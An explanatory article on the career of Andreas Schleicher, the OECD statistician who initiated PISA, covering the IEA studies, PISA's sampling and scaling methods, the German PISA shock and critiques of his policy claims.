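# Andreas Schleicher: from physics in Hamburg to PISA and the OECD's education directorate

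## How did a physics student come to measure schools?

Andreas Schleicher, born in 1964, is a German statistician with a first degree in physics. He directs the work on education and skills at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris and advises its secretary-general on education policy. He had held the post since 2014 when Qian Xiaoyan met him in September 2026, according to Qian's *Interview with OECD Director Schleicher* (2026). He also started PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Michael Gove, a former British education minister, once called him "the father of more revolutions than any German since Karl Marx". Education ministers regularly ask him how to raise their schools' results, according to The Irish Times' *Meet the most influential figure in Irish education* (2024).

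The OECD is a body of mostly rich countries that collects data on its members' economies and public services and advises their governments. It can publish comparisons of schools, but it runs none and cannot order a government to change any. Schleicher's department, the Directorate for Education and Skills, produces many of these comparisons. Besides PISA, it runs a survey of teachers and the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving. It also reviews individual countries' policies, according to the World Bank's short biography, *Andreas Schleicher*.

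Schleicher learned educational testing at the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), an independent cooperative of national research institutions and government agencies. The IEA ran international school tests decades before the OECD did. In 1960 it tested 13-year-olds in twelve countries to find out whether larger comparisons were feasible. A mathematics study followed in 1964 and a survey of six subjects in 1970–71, according to the IEA's history of these early projects.

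An international school test puts the same questions, in translation, to a sample of pupils in each country. The sample has to be representative of all the country's pupils. In the reading study that Schleicher worked on in 1990–91, a country typically tested 1,500 to 3,000 pupils, according to the National Research Council's *Reading Literacy Study* (1995). Researchers picked schools at random, with each school's chance proportional to its size, and then usually tested one whole class in each. Suppose one school has six classes in the right grade and another has three, all of the same size. The first school is twice as likely to be picked, but a child there has a one-in-six chance of being in the tested class, against one in three at the second, so children at both schools are equally likely to take the test. Real samples are less even, so the researchers weighted the pupils' results to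 correct for the remaining unevenness.

### From a Waldorf school to Postlethwaite's seminar

Much of the story of Schleicher's early years comes from Schleicher himself. *Andreas Schleicher's Very Special Education* (2015), on the blog Education State, relays an account from a January 2010 presentation in the European Parliament that he was told in elementary school he would not qualify for higher education. German schools traditionally separate children into academic and vocational tracks at about ten, so such a judgment could have large consequences. When he was ten, his father moved him to a Waldorf school in Hamburg. Waldorf schools follow the ideas of the Austrian philosopher Rudolf Steiner, and their supporters say they have no competitive testing and, in the early years, no grades.

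*The World's Schoolmaster*, Amanda Ripley's 2011 profile for The Atlantic, describes him as a mediocre pupil with little interest in class until teachers at the new school encouraged his liking for science and mathematics. He finished at the top of his class and won a national science prize. His average in the Abitur, the German school-leaving examination, was 1.0, the best possible mark.

Schleicher studied physics at the University of Hamburg, with a focus on statistics according to *Prof. Dr. Andreas Schleicher*, a biography on the site of the German higher-education forum Hochschulforum Digitalisierung. His father was a professor of education, a field that Ripley writes Schleicher thought too soft. In 1986, out of curiosity, he went to a seminar on comparative education taught by Neville Postlethwaite, who called himself an "educational scientist" and argued that one could study schools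 with hard methods.

Postlethwaite was then at the centre of the IEA's work. Late in 1986 the IEA asked him to raise money for its second science study and to clean and analyse the data, which researchers had collected in 1983–84 but not yet fully analysed. This gave him work for a student who could handle statistics.

In *World Class* (2018), his book on school systems, Schleicher recalls that after a few weeks Postlethwaite asked him what he had published. He had published nothing, so Postlethwaite proposed that they start on a first paper. It used cluster analysis, a method that groups cases such as schools or countries by their similarity on several measurements at once, without anyone defining the groups beforehand. Postlethwaite taught him the method, supplied the data, corrected every page and found a publisher, then put only Schleicher's name on the paper. Schleicher remarks that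 in academia this usually works the other way round. He credits two other scholars, Torsten Husén and John Keeves, with shaping his view of education, but he credits Postlethwaite most. Postlethwaite became "like a second father" to him and kept commenting on his papers after Schleicher had left for Paris.

### What he took from physics and medical engineering

Schleicher's first job was at Philips Medical Systems. His superiors there insisted that he test and validate every development and piece of equipment, knowing that customers might sue over a fault. Schleicher thought education ministers at the time were adding one reform on top of another with few experiments, little quality control and little public accountability.

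He drew on medicine more broadly for the idea that diagnosis comes before treatment. A doctor takes a patient's temperature before deciding what to do, whereas schools tend to give all pupils the same lessons and find out at the end of the year, if at all, whether the lessons worked. Doctors also expect research to change how they practise, but he found that teachers expected this much less. He got the habit of comparison from physics. Physicists in different countries share principles and can check one another's results, while educators look at each child individually and distrust comparisons that have to generalise. He writes that his aim was to make education reform "not necessarily less of an art, but more of a science".

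The parallel with medicine is looser than it sounds. A doctor takes a patient's temperature to treat that patient, but an international test samples a few thousand children to produce averages for a country, and no child is diagnosed or treated as a result. That makes it more like public health statistics. Philips checked a machine before hospitals used it, whereas a survey measures school systems after governments have reformed them. To copy Philips, a ministry would try a reform in some schools and not in others before extending it to all of them. Schleicher's complaint about untested reforms is fair, but a survey of pupils only partly remedies the problem.

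His father's objection was more fundamental. Schleicher summed it up for Ripley: "you can't measure what counts in education—the human qualities." An engineer at Philips had a specification to test against, but education has no agreed specification. If the qualities that matter most are ones like kindness or judgement, even a very precise reading test doesn't measure them. One can reply that reading matters too, and that a country that never measures it may fail many children without noticing. That is a good reason to test reading, but it doesn't show that his father was wrong about the other qualities. Much of the later argument over PISA is about this objection.

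Schleicher was still answering the objection more than thirty years after that first seminar, when he wrote in *World Class* that PISA "counts what counts". Ripley reports that Schleicher's father began to take the work more seriously once PISA had become a household name in Germany, though that doesn't mean he agreed with it.

### The reading study of 1990–91

Schleicher became a specialist through the IEA's Reading Literacy Study, which had its international centre at the University of Hamburg. Linnakylä writes in *Lukutaidolla maailmankartalle*, the Finnish national report, that Professor Postlethwaite and Schleicher, a researcher, coordinated the work there. Schleicher was also responsible for analysing the international data.

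The study was large for its time, covering 210,000 pupils aged 9 and 14 in 32 school systems, according to Education Week (1992). Twenty-seven systems tested both age groups, including East and West Germany, which took part separately. Indonesia tested only the younger children, and Botswana, Nigeria, the Philippines and Zimbabwe tested only the older ones. Writing, translating and piloting the questions took from November 1988 to July 1990, and the main testing ran from October 1990 to April 1991, depending on each country's school year. Pupils read stories, explanatory texts and documents in which they had to find information. They also answered questions about their homes and reading habits, and their teachers and head teachers filled in questionnaires.

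The researchers hoped to use those questionnaires to identify what influences reading, but their data were cross-sectional, meaning that they described different pupils at one moment. PISA would later have the same limitation. Cross-sectional data can show that children with many books at home read better, but not that the books are the cause, because homes with many books also differ from other homes in many ways.

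The IEA had tested reading internationally before Schleicher and Postlethwaite created what Ripley calls "the first international reading test", so that description is wrong, at least if taken literally. The IEA's 1960 trial included reading comprehension in twelve countries, although some of the national samples were only partly representative. In 1970–71 the IEA ran a full study of reading comprehension, which ended when Schleicher was six or had just turned seven. It covered 15 school systems and tested pupils aged 10 and 14 and others in their last year of secondary school.

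The organisers of the 1990–91 study meant it as the first large baseline against which countries could measure later changes in literacy. Critics had faulted earlier studies for comparing unlike groups of pupils, and John Guthrie, an American reading researcher, told Education Week that the new study's methodological rigour was "unprecedented" in an international study. Guthrie was not an independent judge, since he sat on the project's steering committee. Saying that two people "created" the study also gives them too much of the credit. The steering committee and the coordinators of the national teams made the decisions together, and the questions went through several rounds of international meetings before the final selection.

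Schleicher told Ripley that people in the education world of 1986 dealt with every subject "except looking at reality". That may have been true of the professors he met in Germany, but it is harsh on the IEA, which by then had been testing children for a quarter of a century. Its reading study of 1970–71 had traced differences between pupils and between schools largely to home background, and had found that teaching methods played only a minor part. In Postlethwaite's seminar, Schleicher encountered an established line of research that few ministers paid attention to.

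Schleicher co-wrote the introduction to the main report, *The IEA Study of Reading Literacy* (Elley, Schleicher and colleagues, 1994). He and the New Zealand researcher Warwick Elley also wrote its chapter on differences in achievement between countries, the kind of comparison that later made Schleicher famous. His last post before the OECD was Director for Analysis at the IEA, according to his official OECD biography, *Andreas Schleicher*, which gives no dates for the post. Since he was already in charge of the international analysis in Hamburg, the title may describe that job or a continuation of it.

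### An uncertain order of events, and a doctorate that probably never was

The order of Schleicher's early career is unclear. He writes that he came to education after studying physics and working "for some years in the medical industry", which would put his job at Philips first. But he also dates his meeting with Postlethwaite to 1986, and Education State dates his physics degree to 1988. If both dates are right, he was still a student when they met at the seminar, and he had little time to spend several years at Philips before taking up educational research. The job most likely overlapped with his studies or his first years of work with Postlethwaite, but this is a guess, because no account gives dates for his time at Philips.

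Schleicher took his second degree, a Master of Science in mathematics, at Deakin University in Australia in 1992. The OECD's biography lists the subject as mathematics and statistics. He was also responsible for the analysis in Hamburg of the reading test, which pupils sat in 1990 and 1991, so he may have studied from a distance or spent only part of the time in Australia. The biographies don't cover this. Postlethwaite's circle had Australian connections, including Malcolm Rosier of the Australian Council for Educational Research, who coordinated the science study, and Schleicher may have come to enrol at Deakin through them.

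Some websites also give him a doctorate. *Andreas Schleicher*, an entry on the scholar-ranking site AcademicInfluence, lists a bachelor's degree, a master's and a PhD, all in statistics from Hamburg. It omits both physics and Deakin, so it is wrong about the two degrees that other sources agree on, and there is little reason to trust it about the PhD. The Asia Society's *PISA Chief Explains the Data* (2010) also introduces him as "Dr.", and the page of Hochschulforum Digitalisierung has "Prof. Dr." in its heading, though the highest degree in the text below is the Master of Science.

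Schleicher probably does not have a doctorate. His official OECD biography lists his prizes and an honorary professorship at Heidelberg but no PhD, which a biography that lists honours would be unlikely to omit. The author's note to Schleicher (2008), an opinion piece in the German magazine Physik Journal, also mentions no doctorate, only that he studied physics and mathematics. The honorary professorship, which dates from 2006, may have led people to assume he has a PhD.

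The Hamburg centre finished its work on the reading study in 1993 and sent its data tapes to the IEA's headquarters. A year later Schleicher moved to Paris to join the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. The OECD was already publishing comparisons of education, but they were based mainly on how many years people had spent in school, which is a poor guide to what they had learned.

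## How was PISA created, and what does it measure?

In 1995, a year after moving to Paris, Schleicher met senior education officials from 28 countries at the OECD. Some of them boasted that they had the best school system in the world. He proposed a test that would let them compare what their pupils had learned, and most replied that it couldn't be done, shouldn't be done or was no business of an international organisation. Schleicher recalls that he had thirty seconds to decide whether to drop the idea. He handed a yellow sticky note to his superior, Thomas J. Alexander, who directed the OECD's work on education and employment. In it he suggested that Alexander admit there was no full consensus yet and ask the countries whether they would try a pilot. Alexander became the project's keenest promoter.

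*The World's Schoolmaster*, by Ripley, tells it a little differently. Schleicher and his colleagues pitched the test to sceptical education ministers in April 1996, and Alexander persuaded them that their countries could not stay competitive without knowing what their pupils had learned. These may have been two different meetings, since one account mentions officials and the other ministers. If there was only one, 1995 fits better, because Schleicher writes that 28 countries signed up two years after the meeting, and PISA's founding is usually dated to 1997.

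PISA began as a pilot, and for two years the OECD gave it no budget. Schleicher now thinks this was probably its greatest strength. With millions to spend, he argues, the OECD would have hired engineers to build a test that belonged to the organisation and not to the people responsible for changing schools. Instead, he relied on hundreds of educators and scientists from the participating countries to work out what to test and how. Turner and Adams write that the OECD later commissioned the work from a consortium led by the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER).

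### Who else made PISA?

Raymond Adams of ACER co-ordinated that consortium, and Schleicher calls him the principal architect of PISA's methods. The OECD's technical report on the 2003 round also credits Adams's "creative work". *Group To Launch New International Assessment* (Manzo, 1999) reports that Eugene Owen, an American education statistician, chaired the OECD committee that recommended the test. Owen was happy with the existing international tests, but said the OECD needed results more regularly. Experts in each country proposed and rated questions, and a board of government representatives decided what PISA would assess and how it would report the results.

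Schleicher can fairly be called PISA's founder in the sense that he proposed the test and persisted when most officials rejected it. But he did not design its statistical methods, he could not launch it without Alexander and the governments, and much of what he proposed built on the IEA tests he had worked on with Postlethwaite. "Initiator" is more exact, though even that depends partly on his own memory, since he is the source of the sticky note story.

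### What the questions are about

The OECD designed PISA to run every three years, testing one of its three subjects in depth each time and the other two more briefly. Reading was the main subject in 2000 and took up about two-thirds of the questions. The IEA's mathematics and science study tests how well pupils have mastered a curriculum, whereas PISA tests whether they can apply what they know to problems they may not have seen before. Manzo reported in 1999 that the OECD would also try to assess problem-solving, teamwork and civic participation, but the first round's additional topics were how pupils manage their own learning and how familiar they are with computers.

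Some critics said it was unfair to set pupils problems they had not met in school. Schleicher answers that life is unfair too, and that the real test is whether people can solve problems nobody can anticipate today. This defence is reasonable, but such questions make it harder to judge schools by their pupils' scores. When a question depends less on what schools teach, the answer may depend more on what pupils learn at home.

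PISA overlaps with school curricula more than this exchange suggests. For the 2018 round, experts in 65 countries and regions rated the reading questions. On average, they judged 63% to be standard curriculum material and 9% outside the curriculum, according to the OECD's *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?*. They considered 76% highly relevant to preparing pupils for life. These are opinions, mostly from people who help to run PISA in their own countries. Better evidence comes from a study of 30,000 Canadian students, mentioned by Ripley, in which PISA scores predicted who would go on to college more accurately than school grades did.

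### From a sample of pupils to a score

PISA tests pupils aged about 15 years and 3 months to 16 years and 2 months. In almost all OECD countries, nearly everyone that age is still at school, so a sample drawn from schools covers most of the age group. The pupils are also near the end of compulsory schooling, so their answers reflect what they have learned up to then, not just in one year's lessons.

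Countries pick schools much as they do for the IEA's reading study, but then draw 15-year-olds at random from the whole school instead of testing one class. A country therefore can't raise its average by making weak pupils repeat a year, as it might in a test of one grade. The standard minimum is 5,000 pupils, although very small countries test the whole age group. Ripley gives the American sample as 5,233 pupils in 165 schools, or about 32 per school.

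Before the first round, Iris Rotberg, an education researcher at George Washington University, told Manzo that comparisons between countries might not be valid. She said countries differed in how they selected pupils for such tests and in how many disadvantaged pupils they had. Common sampling rules can deal with the first problem if countries follow them, but not with the second. A country with many poor children may have a low average even if its schools are good, though the average still correctly describes what its 15-year-olds can do.

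The test lasts two hours, but the full set of questions would take about six and a half. The organisers therefore divide the questions among different booklets and give each pupil one. This lets PISA cover a subject broadly without exhausting the pupils. But nobody can compare two pupils by counting their correct answers, because one may have had an easier booklet.

In the early rounds, the statisticians solved this with the Rasch model, a formula for the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly:

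P(correct) = e^(a−d) / (1 + e^(a−d))

Here a is the pupil's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. If the pupil's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. If it is one unit below, the chance is 27%.

Suppose one pupil gets a booklet in which every question has difficulty 0 and answers 73% of them correctly. Another gets a booklet in which every question has difficulty 1 and answers 50% correctly. The formula gives both pupils an ability of 1, because the second pupil's questions were harder. Real booklets mix easy and hard questions, and PISA has to estimate the difficulties from the pupils' answers, but the principle is the same.

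The statisticians then rescaled abilities so that the average across OECD countries was 500 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, was 100. If the average ability were 0.5 and the standard deviation 1, a pupil with ability 1 would be half a standard deviation above average and score 550. According to a US government table, *Percentage distribution of 15-year-olds at selected reading literacy proficiency levels, by country* (2002), pupils who score below 335 may be able to read in the technical sense, but have serious difficulty using reading to learn anything else.

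A single pupil's score is imprecise because it rests on one booklet. PISA therefore gives each pupil several "plausible values", which are random draws from the range of abilities that fit the pupil's answers and background. Analysts use all of these values to estimate averages and differences between groups, but the values are not suitable as marks for individual pupils.

Later rounds repeat some old questions so that statisticians can place new scores on the earlier scale. The average can move away from 500, and in science it was 482 in 2025.

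The scaling has also become more flexible. The original model gave each question the same difficulty everywhere, although a question may be harder in one language than in another for reasons unrelated to ability. By 2018 the OECD allowed a question to have different statistical properties in a particular country or language if the common ones fitted badly. In 58 of 79 countries and regions, more than 85% of the reading questions still used the common values. The computer-based reading test had also become adaptive, so a pupil's earlier answers influenced which questions came next. Vietnam's answers fitted the model so badly that the OECD could not validly report the country's results on the common scale. The OECD's reviewers thought coaching on PISA-like questions was the most plausible explanation.

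### The first results and the German shock

Pupils in 32 countries took the first test in the spring of 2000. The 1999 announcement had named Russia, China and Brazil as the participants from outside the OECD, but the results include Latvia and Liechtenstein and not China. Before publication the OECD showed each country only its own scores, so governments had to agree to publish without knowing how they ranked. The results came out on 4 December 2001, after newspapers had leaked the rankings.

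Finland came first in reading. Germany came 21st of 31, with an average of 484, only 16 points below the OECD average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of pupils across the OECD read better than the average German pupil. Germany also had the widest gap between strong and weak readers. Germans were shocked mainly because they had believed their schools were among the best in the world. The "PISA shock" dominated newspapers and television for months, and a prime-time quiz show was named after the test.

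Schleicher attributes much of the shock to the differences between schools, which he says accounted for close to 50% of the variation in pupils' scores in Germany but only 5% in Finland. The OECD's *Knowledge and Skills for Life* (2001), the first PISA report, also shows a large contrast, but its figures for reading are higher, at 59.8% in Germany and 12.3% in Finland. The Finnish figures for the other two subjects were 8.1% and 6.6%. Schleicher's numbers may come from another round, since the share changes over time. The OECD put Finland's at 8% in 2009.

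An example with four pupils, who score 400, 450, 550 and 600, shows what such a percentage means. If the two weaker pupils go to one school and the two stronger pupils go to another, the schools average 425 and 575, and differences between schools make up 90% of the variation in scores. If the pupils with 400 and 600 go to one school and those with 450 and 550 go to the other, both schools average 500 and the share is zero, although each pupil's score is the same as before.

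Germany sorts children into tracks at about age ten, so one would expect a high percentage even if every school taught equally well. Schleicher may be right that in Germany it "very much mattered" which school a child attended, but the percentage alone doesn't show this. One would also need to know how the same child would have done in another school.

His point about social class has more support in the data. According to the OECD's first report, about two-thirds of the variation between German schools was associated with their pupils' social background. This fits his view that the tracks reinforced the class structure but doesn't prove it, because children from richer homes may already have been ahead at age ten. The comparison also showed that the link between background and results was much weaker in some other countries. Many Germans had assumed that poor children do badly everywhere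 and that governments can do little about it.

Reforms followed, and Edelgard Bulmahn, the federal education minister, set out a long-term plan, although the states run Germany's schools. The states accepted national education standards, which had been hard to imagine before. Federal spending on education virtually doubled in the early 2000s, nurseries took on more teaching, and disadvantaged and immigrant pupils got more support. But bad results alone do not lead to reform. In Hungary, differences between schools accounted for an even larger share of the variation in reading scores, 67.2%, and PISA led to no significant policy change there.

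Schleicher writes that by 2009 Germany had improved significantly in both quality and equity. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the reforms. The pupils who took the 2009 test were already about seven or eight when the first results came out, so they were too old to benefit from better nurseries.

### The French objection

French pupils did not do well in the first round either, and many observers in France concluded that the test was flawed. Adams checked by comparing all the countries again on only the questions that the French had prepared or had rated highly for their relevance to France. The results were very similar, and Schleicher recalls that the dispute soon died down.

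*Analysis of PISA 2006 Preferred Items Ranking Using the Percent-Correct Method* (Adams, Berezner and Jakubowski, 2010) describes how ACER later repeated the exercise for many countries with the 2006 science test. Countries had rated the new questions from 1 to 5 before the final selection. For each country, the researchers took the questions it had rated highest and ranked all the countries again by their average percentage of correct answers. France had given 36 questions its top rating. It ranked 25th in the official results and 33rd on those 36 questions alone. When the researchers added 22 older questions that no country had rated, France ranked 25th again.

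French experts could not pick questions that favoured French pupils. Some countries did move up when ranked on the questions they preferred, such as Macao, which rose from 17th to 12th. Adams and colleagues concluded that a test needs a large pool of questions because a small one makes rankings unstable. Adams and Berezner worked for ACER and Jakubowski for the OECD, so this was not an independent check, but the method is simple and the result for France is hard to dismiss.

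But the comparison addresses a narrower complaint than some critics had, because every question in it had already gone through PISA's development process. Choosing different PISA questions does not address the objection that schools should teach literature or history and that PISA tests the wrong things altogether. In 2018, French experts judged that 82% of the reading questions were highly relevant to life but that fewer than half were standard material in French schools.

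### The quarrel of December 2007

With the 2006 round, countries had three sets of results and could look for a trend. The German scores, as given by Jahnke, in *Die jüngsten Pisa-Resultate*, had risen in every subject each time:

| Subject | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 484 | 491 | 495 |
| Mathematics | 490 | 503 | 504 |
| Science | 487 | 502 | 516 |

Manfred Prenzel, who headed PISA in Germany, helped present the results in Berlin on 4 December 2007. According to German History in Documents and Images, education politicians credited their own reforms, especially for the gains in science. Prenzel and the ministers read the figures as progress equal to about eight months of teaching, but Schleicher would not accept that German pupils had improved.

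Jahnke, a professor of mathematics education and an opponent of PISA, had a low opinion of both sides. He guessed, without offering evidence, that Schleicher's camp denied the progress because Germany had not introduced comprehensive schools. Schleicher later attributed the controversy over the 2006 results to politicians finding a low rank easier to explain than a failure to improve, though he did not single out Germany.

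He had good technical reasons to be cautious. Each round tested different pupils with largely different questions. The biggest gain was in science, whose test had changed most because 2006 was the first round with science as the main subject. Since 2003, mathematics had risen by one point and reading by four, too little to distinguish from chance in samples of this size.

Prenzel's side also had evidence. Germany's science score had already risen by 15 points between 2000 and 2003, before science became the main subject, and scores in all three subjects were higher in 2006 than in 2000. Jahnke objected that one more correct answer raises a pupil's score by 22 to 45 points, so the average German pupil had gained barely half an answer in six years. This objection is weak, because an average over thousands of pupils can reliably show a change much smaller than one answer. He also suggested that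 pupils had simply got better at taking tests, which is harder to rule out.

German pupils probably improved somewhat between 2000 and 2006, but it is uncertain how much they improved in science. The ministers' claim to credit was weaker than Prenzel's claim of progress, because most pupils who took the 2006 test were already in separate tracks when the first results appeared. Any reform had only their few remaining years of school to affect them.

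Germany also tested about 45,000 pupils beyond the international sample so that it could compare its states, and published these results under the PISA name. After the quarrel, the OECD warned that it might withdraw the right to use the name for national tests.

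## What has he argued and done as director, and what do critics say?

At the OECD, Schleicher headed the Indicators and Analysis Division, then became Deputy Director and, in 2014, Director for Education and Skills. Many accounts wrongly date his appointment as Director to 2012. Barbara Ischinger headed the directorate from January 2006 until the end of March 2014, according to the University of Göttingen's *Prof. Dr. Barbara Ischinger*. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) listed Schleicher as Deputy Director when he gave evidence to British MPs on 5 March 2014. The OECD (2014) was calling him Director by 30 July.

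He therefore took over between April and July 2014. He may have been acting director for part of those months, but hardly from 2012, when Ischinger still had the job. The error may come from the department's change of name. In May 2012 she was head of the "Directorate for Education", according to DW's *Ischinger, Dr. Barbara* (2012), and the department later added "Skills" to its name. Someone who saw Schleicher's new title could easily have missed the word "Deputy".

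### Influence without power over schools

His influence comes mainly from published comparisons, because governments use them to set goals. Brazil joined PISA although its president, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, must have expected the country to rank near the bottom. Cardoso told Schleicher that Brazilian pupils were getting good marks despite low standards, so nobody saw a need to improve. The government later told every secondary school how much it had to improve to reach the OECD average by 2021.

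Japanese pupils did well when they had to reproduce what they had learned, but much less well on open-ended questions. The government added PISA-style questions to its national test, and between 2006 and 2009 Japan improved faster on open-ended questions than any other OECD country. Schleicher counts this as a success, and it may well be one. But some of his critics fear that governments will change what their schools test to match what the OECD tests, as Japan did.

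In its country reviews, the directorate compares a country's policies with those of countries that have similar problems but better results, then makes specific recommendations. Schleicher also advises politicians in person. In February 2008 the American senator Edward Kennedy set aside twenty minutes for him but kept him for almost three hours. He later sat on the committee that advised Massachusetts on Race to the Top, a federal programme that had states compete over school reform, and on the committee that validated the Common Core, standards for what American pupils should know in each grade.

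After the 2009 PISA results, he organised the first International Summit on the Teaching Profession with Arne Duncan, then the US education secretary, and Fred van Leeuwen of Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions. It took place in New York in 2011, and there has been one every year since. A country can take part only if it sends both its minister and its national union leader, who sit next to each other. The aim is for them to hear how ministers and unions abroad resolved the same deadlock. Schleicher does not expect the participants to agree, and he judges the meetings by the quality of the discussion, so it is hard to say what they have changed in schools.

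The OECD's biography of Schleicher quotes praise from two ministers. Duncan said "he tells me the truth", and Michael Gove called him "the most important man in English education". Both were pushing through their own reforms at the time. Schleicher himself writes that policy makers tend to use PISA selectively, often to support what they are already doing, so a minister's praise doesn't prove that he changed the minister's mind.

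In 2009 the political parties in Schleicher's home city, Hamburg, agreed to separate children less sharply into different types of school, a change he thought the evidence supported. Parents of children in the academic track campaigned against it, and voters overturned it in a referendum in July 2010. Schleicher says it failed because its supporters had not worked hard enough to convince parents.

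### The argument of *World Class*

In *World Class*, Schleicher first disputes beliefs that he thinks hold countries back, such as the belief that poor children will always do badly. He accepts that results are linked to social background in every country that takes part in PISA, but the link is stronger in some countries than in others, as Germans learned in 2001. He writes that in the 2015 science test, the most disadvantaged tenth of pupils in Estonia and Vietnam did as well as the average pupil in the OECD.

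This is less simple than it sounds, because his chart sorts pupils into tenths on an international scale rather than within their own country. Only about 5% of Estonian pupils were in the poorest fifth on that scale, so the Estonian figure describes a small group. In Vietnam the share was 76%, which makes the Vietnamese figure far more impressive, although the OECD could not validly report Vietnam's results in the next round.

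Another belief, that better schools need more money, fits the data only for countries that spend less than $50,000 on each pupil between the ages of 6 and 15. Among those countries, higher spenders get better results, and spending accounts statistically for 41% of the variation in average science scores. Among countries above that level, which include most of the OECD, the figure is 1%. Luxembourg spends more than $187,000 and Hungary $47,000, yet their pupils perform equally well.

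Bangs (2018), a member of Education International, reviewed Schleicher's book from the unions' side in *A world class education by the man who should know*. He objected that spending cuts hurt schools in England and that even the best manager cannot save enough to hide the cuts. Both men can be right, because a comparison of rich countries at one moment doesn't show what happens to a school that loses part of its budget.

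They also disagree about class size. Schleicher allows that smaller classes may help if all else is equal, but governments have limited money, and he would rather they spent it on teachers. Between 2005 and 2014 OECD countries cut the size of lower-secondary classes by an average of 6%. Over roughly the same period, teachers' pay at that level rose by only 6% in real terms and fell in a third of the countries. Bangs thought it unfair to make teachers choose between pay and smaller classes, and cited an analysis of PISA data by the American researcher Linda Darling-Hammond that linked large classes to teacher shortages, though that link is also a correlation. Schleicher's point about cost is sound, but his evidence is mainly that high-scoring systems tend to prioritise good teachers over small classes, which doesn't show how much smaller classes would help.

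Schleicher's claims are better supported when they only describe something. For example, he used the Survey of Adult Skills, which tested teachers along with other adults, to show that the average teacher scored in the middle third of graduates in every country with comparable data. People had often told him that the best school systems recruit their teachers from the top third. Yet Estonian and South Korean pupils are among the best in mathematics, and their teachers have only average numeracy.

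The book then describes what strong school systems share. In 2009 Schleicher and Marc Tucker, who headed an American education policy centre, brought together a group to study them. Its main finding was that countries with strong systems expect every child to reach high standards, instead of sorting children early. These countries choose and train teachers carefully, set clear goals, and let teachers work out how to meet them. They also send strong heads and teachers to the most difficult schools and keep their policies consistent over many years.

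A list like this comes from looking at successful countries, and struggling countries may do some of the same things. It is also easier to trust teachers when pupils are already doing well. Schleicher acknowledges the problem, writing that birds sing every day when the sun rises, but the sun doesn't rise because they sing. He adds that PISA does not presume to tell countries what they should do, although he called the last chapter "What to do now".

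Bangs thought the book's greatest strength was what it said about teachers, whom Schleicher wants governments to treat as independent professionals. Schleicher also wants unions to help design reforms, and he blames bad relations partly on governments, saying that "every education system gets the teachers' unions it deserves". Bangs was less happy with PISA's league tables and the book's openness to academies and school vouchers. He had known Schleicher since PISA began, and his organisation helps run the summits, so he was a friendly reviewer, but he still criticised the book where it differed from union policy.

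The last chapter rests on the claim that the routine skills that are easiest to teach and test are also the easiest to automate, for which Schleicher draws on the economist David Autor. He thinks schools were right to concentrate on facts and routine skills as long as people could expect what they learned there to last a lifetime. With automation, he argues, people gain less from repeating what they have learned and more from applying it to something new. He still thinks facts are useful, since "we always learn by learning something".

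He also did not expect machines to leave most people without work. At school he had written an essay on a play about the Silesian weavers' uprising of the 1840s. He writes that industry eliminated the weavers' tasks, but that the trade later offered more and better-paid jobs. He warns that education may not stay ahead of technology. His argument depends on non-routine thinking remaining hard to automate, which was a safer assumption in 2018 than it is now.

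### Memorising and the revolving door

Schleicher argues that routine learning is losing its value, and cites as evidence how pupils study mathematics. The 2012 PISA survey included four questions about this, each with three statements about ways of learning. One statement in each question was about memorising, such as learning by heart or going through the same examples again and again. The index of memorisation counts how many times a pupil chose that statement, from 0 to 4.

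The researchers then compared the index with pupils' answers to individual test questions. According to the OECD's *Is memorisation a good strategy for learning mathematics?* (2016), 87% of pupils correctly answered the easiest published question, about a simple bar chart. Pupils who memorised did about as well on it as the others, and in Albania, Lithuania and Slovenia they did better. Only 3% correctly answered the hardest question, which required several steps of geometry about a revolving door. On that question, each extra point on the index was associated with an almost 31% drop in what the OECD called the chance of success.

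Strictly speaking, the 31% is a fall in the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Here it is about 0.69 for each extra point on the index. A pupil with a 3% chance of solving the revolving-door question has odds of 0.03 / 0.97, or 0.031. With one more point, the odds fall to 0.031 × 0.69, or 0.021, which is a chance of about 2.1%. The chance, like the odds, falls by almost a third, because the two are nearly equal when small.

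On an easy question, the same odds ratio would reduce a pupil's chance of success by a much smaller proportion than the odds. A pupil with an 87% chance of success has odds of 6.7. Cutting those odds to 4.6 would lower the chance only to 82%.

Four points separate the pupils who always chose memorising from those who never did. Raising 0.69 to the fourth power gives 0.23, so the first group's odds are less than a quarter of the second's. This is why the OECD wrote that the heaviest memorisers were four times less likely to solve the problem. The pattern extends beyond the two extreme questions. Schleicher plots the odds ratios for questions of all levels of difficulty, averaged over 48 education systems, and difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in them. Pupils who study by connecting new ideas to what they know show the opposite pattern, doing relatively better as questions get harder.

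The figures do not show that memorising made pupils fail. PISA surveyed each pupil only once, so weakness in mathematics may have come first, and pupils who don't understand a topic may resort to learning it by heart. The OECD found that memorisers were more anxious about mathematics, less interested in it and less persistent. Some may also have had teachers who set only routine problems, which would explain both why they memorised and why they couldn't solve the revolving door problem. Researchers would have to teach similar pupils in different ways and then test them, or at least follow the same pupils over time, to separate these explanations.

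The index is also weak because pupils had to pick one statement out of three, so someone who memorises a formula and also works out why it is true could report only one of these habits. In *How teachers teach and students learn*, the OECD working paper on these data, Echazarra, Salinas and colleagues (2016) concluded that top pupils cannot rely on memory alone, and endorsed no particular method of teaching or learning. Schleicher goes further, writing that memorising helps pupils less and less as tasks get harder. He may be right, but these data can't show whether memorising helps at all. He also says that the harder PISA questions are a better guide to tomorrow's world, but the figures do not test this.

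### Does the advice outrun the evidence?

Mark Schneider, a former head of the US government's education statistics agency, had criticized PISA more broadly in the autumn 2009 issue of the American journal Education Next. He argued that American states should think twice before taking part, and that the policy advice that came with PISA did not rest on solid research. Schleicher replied in the same journal with "Defending PISA", writing that if Schneider doubted PISA was useful, he should ask whether the United States had used it effectively under his own leadership. That may be a fair question, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the OECD's advice could lack evidence even if the United States had wasted its PISA results.

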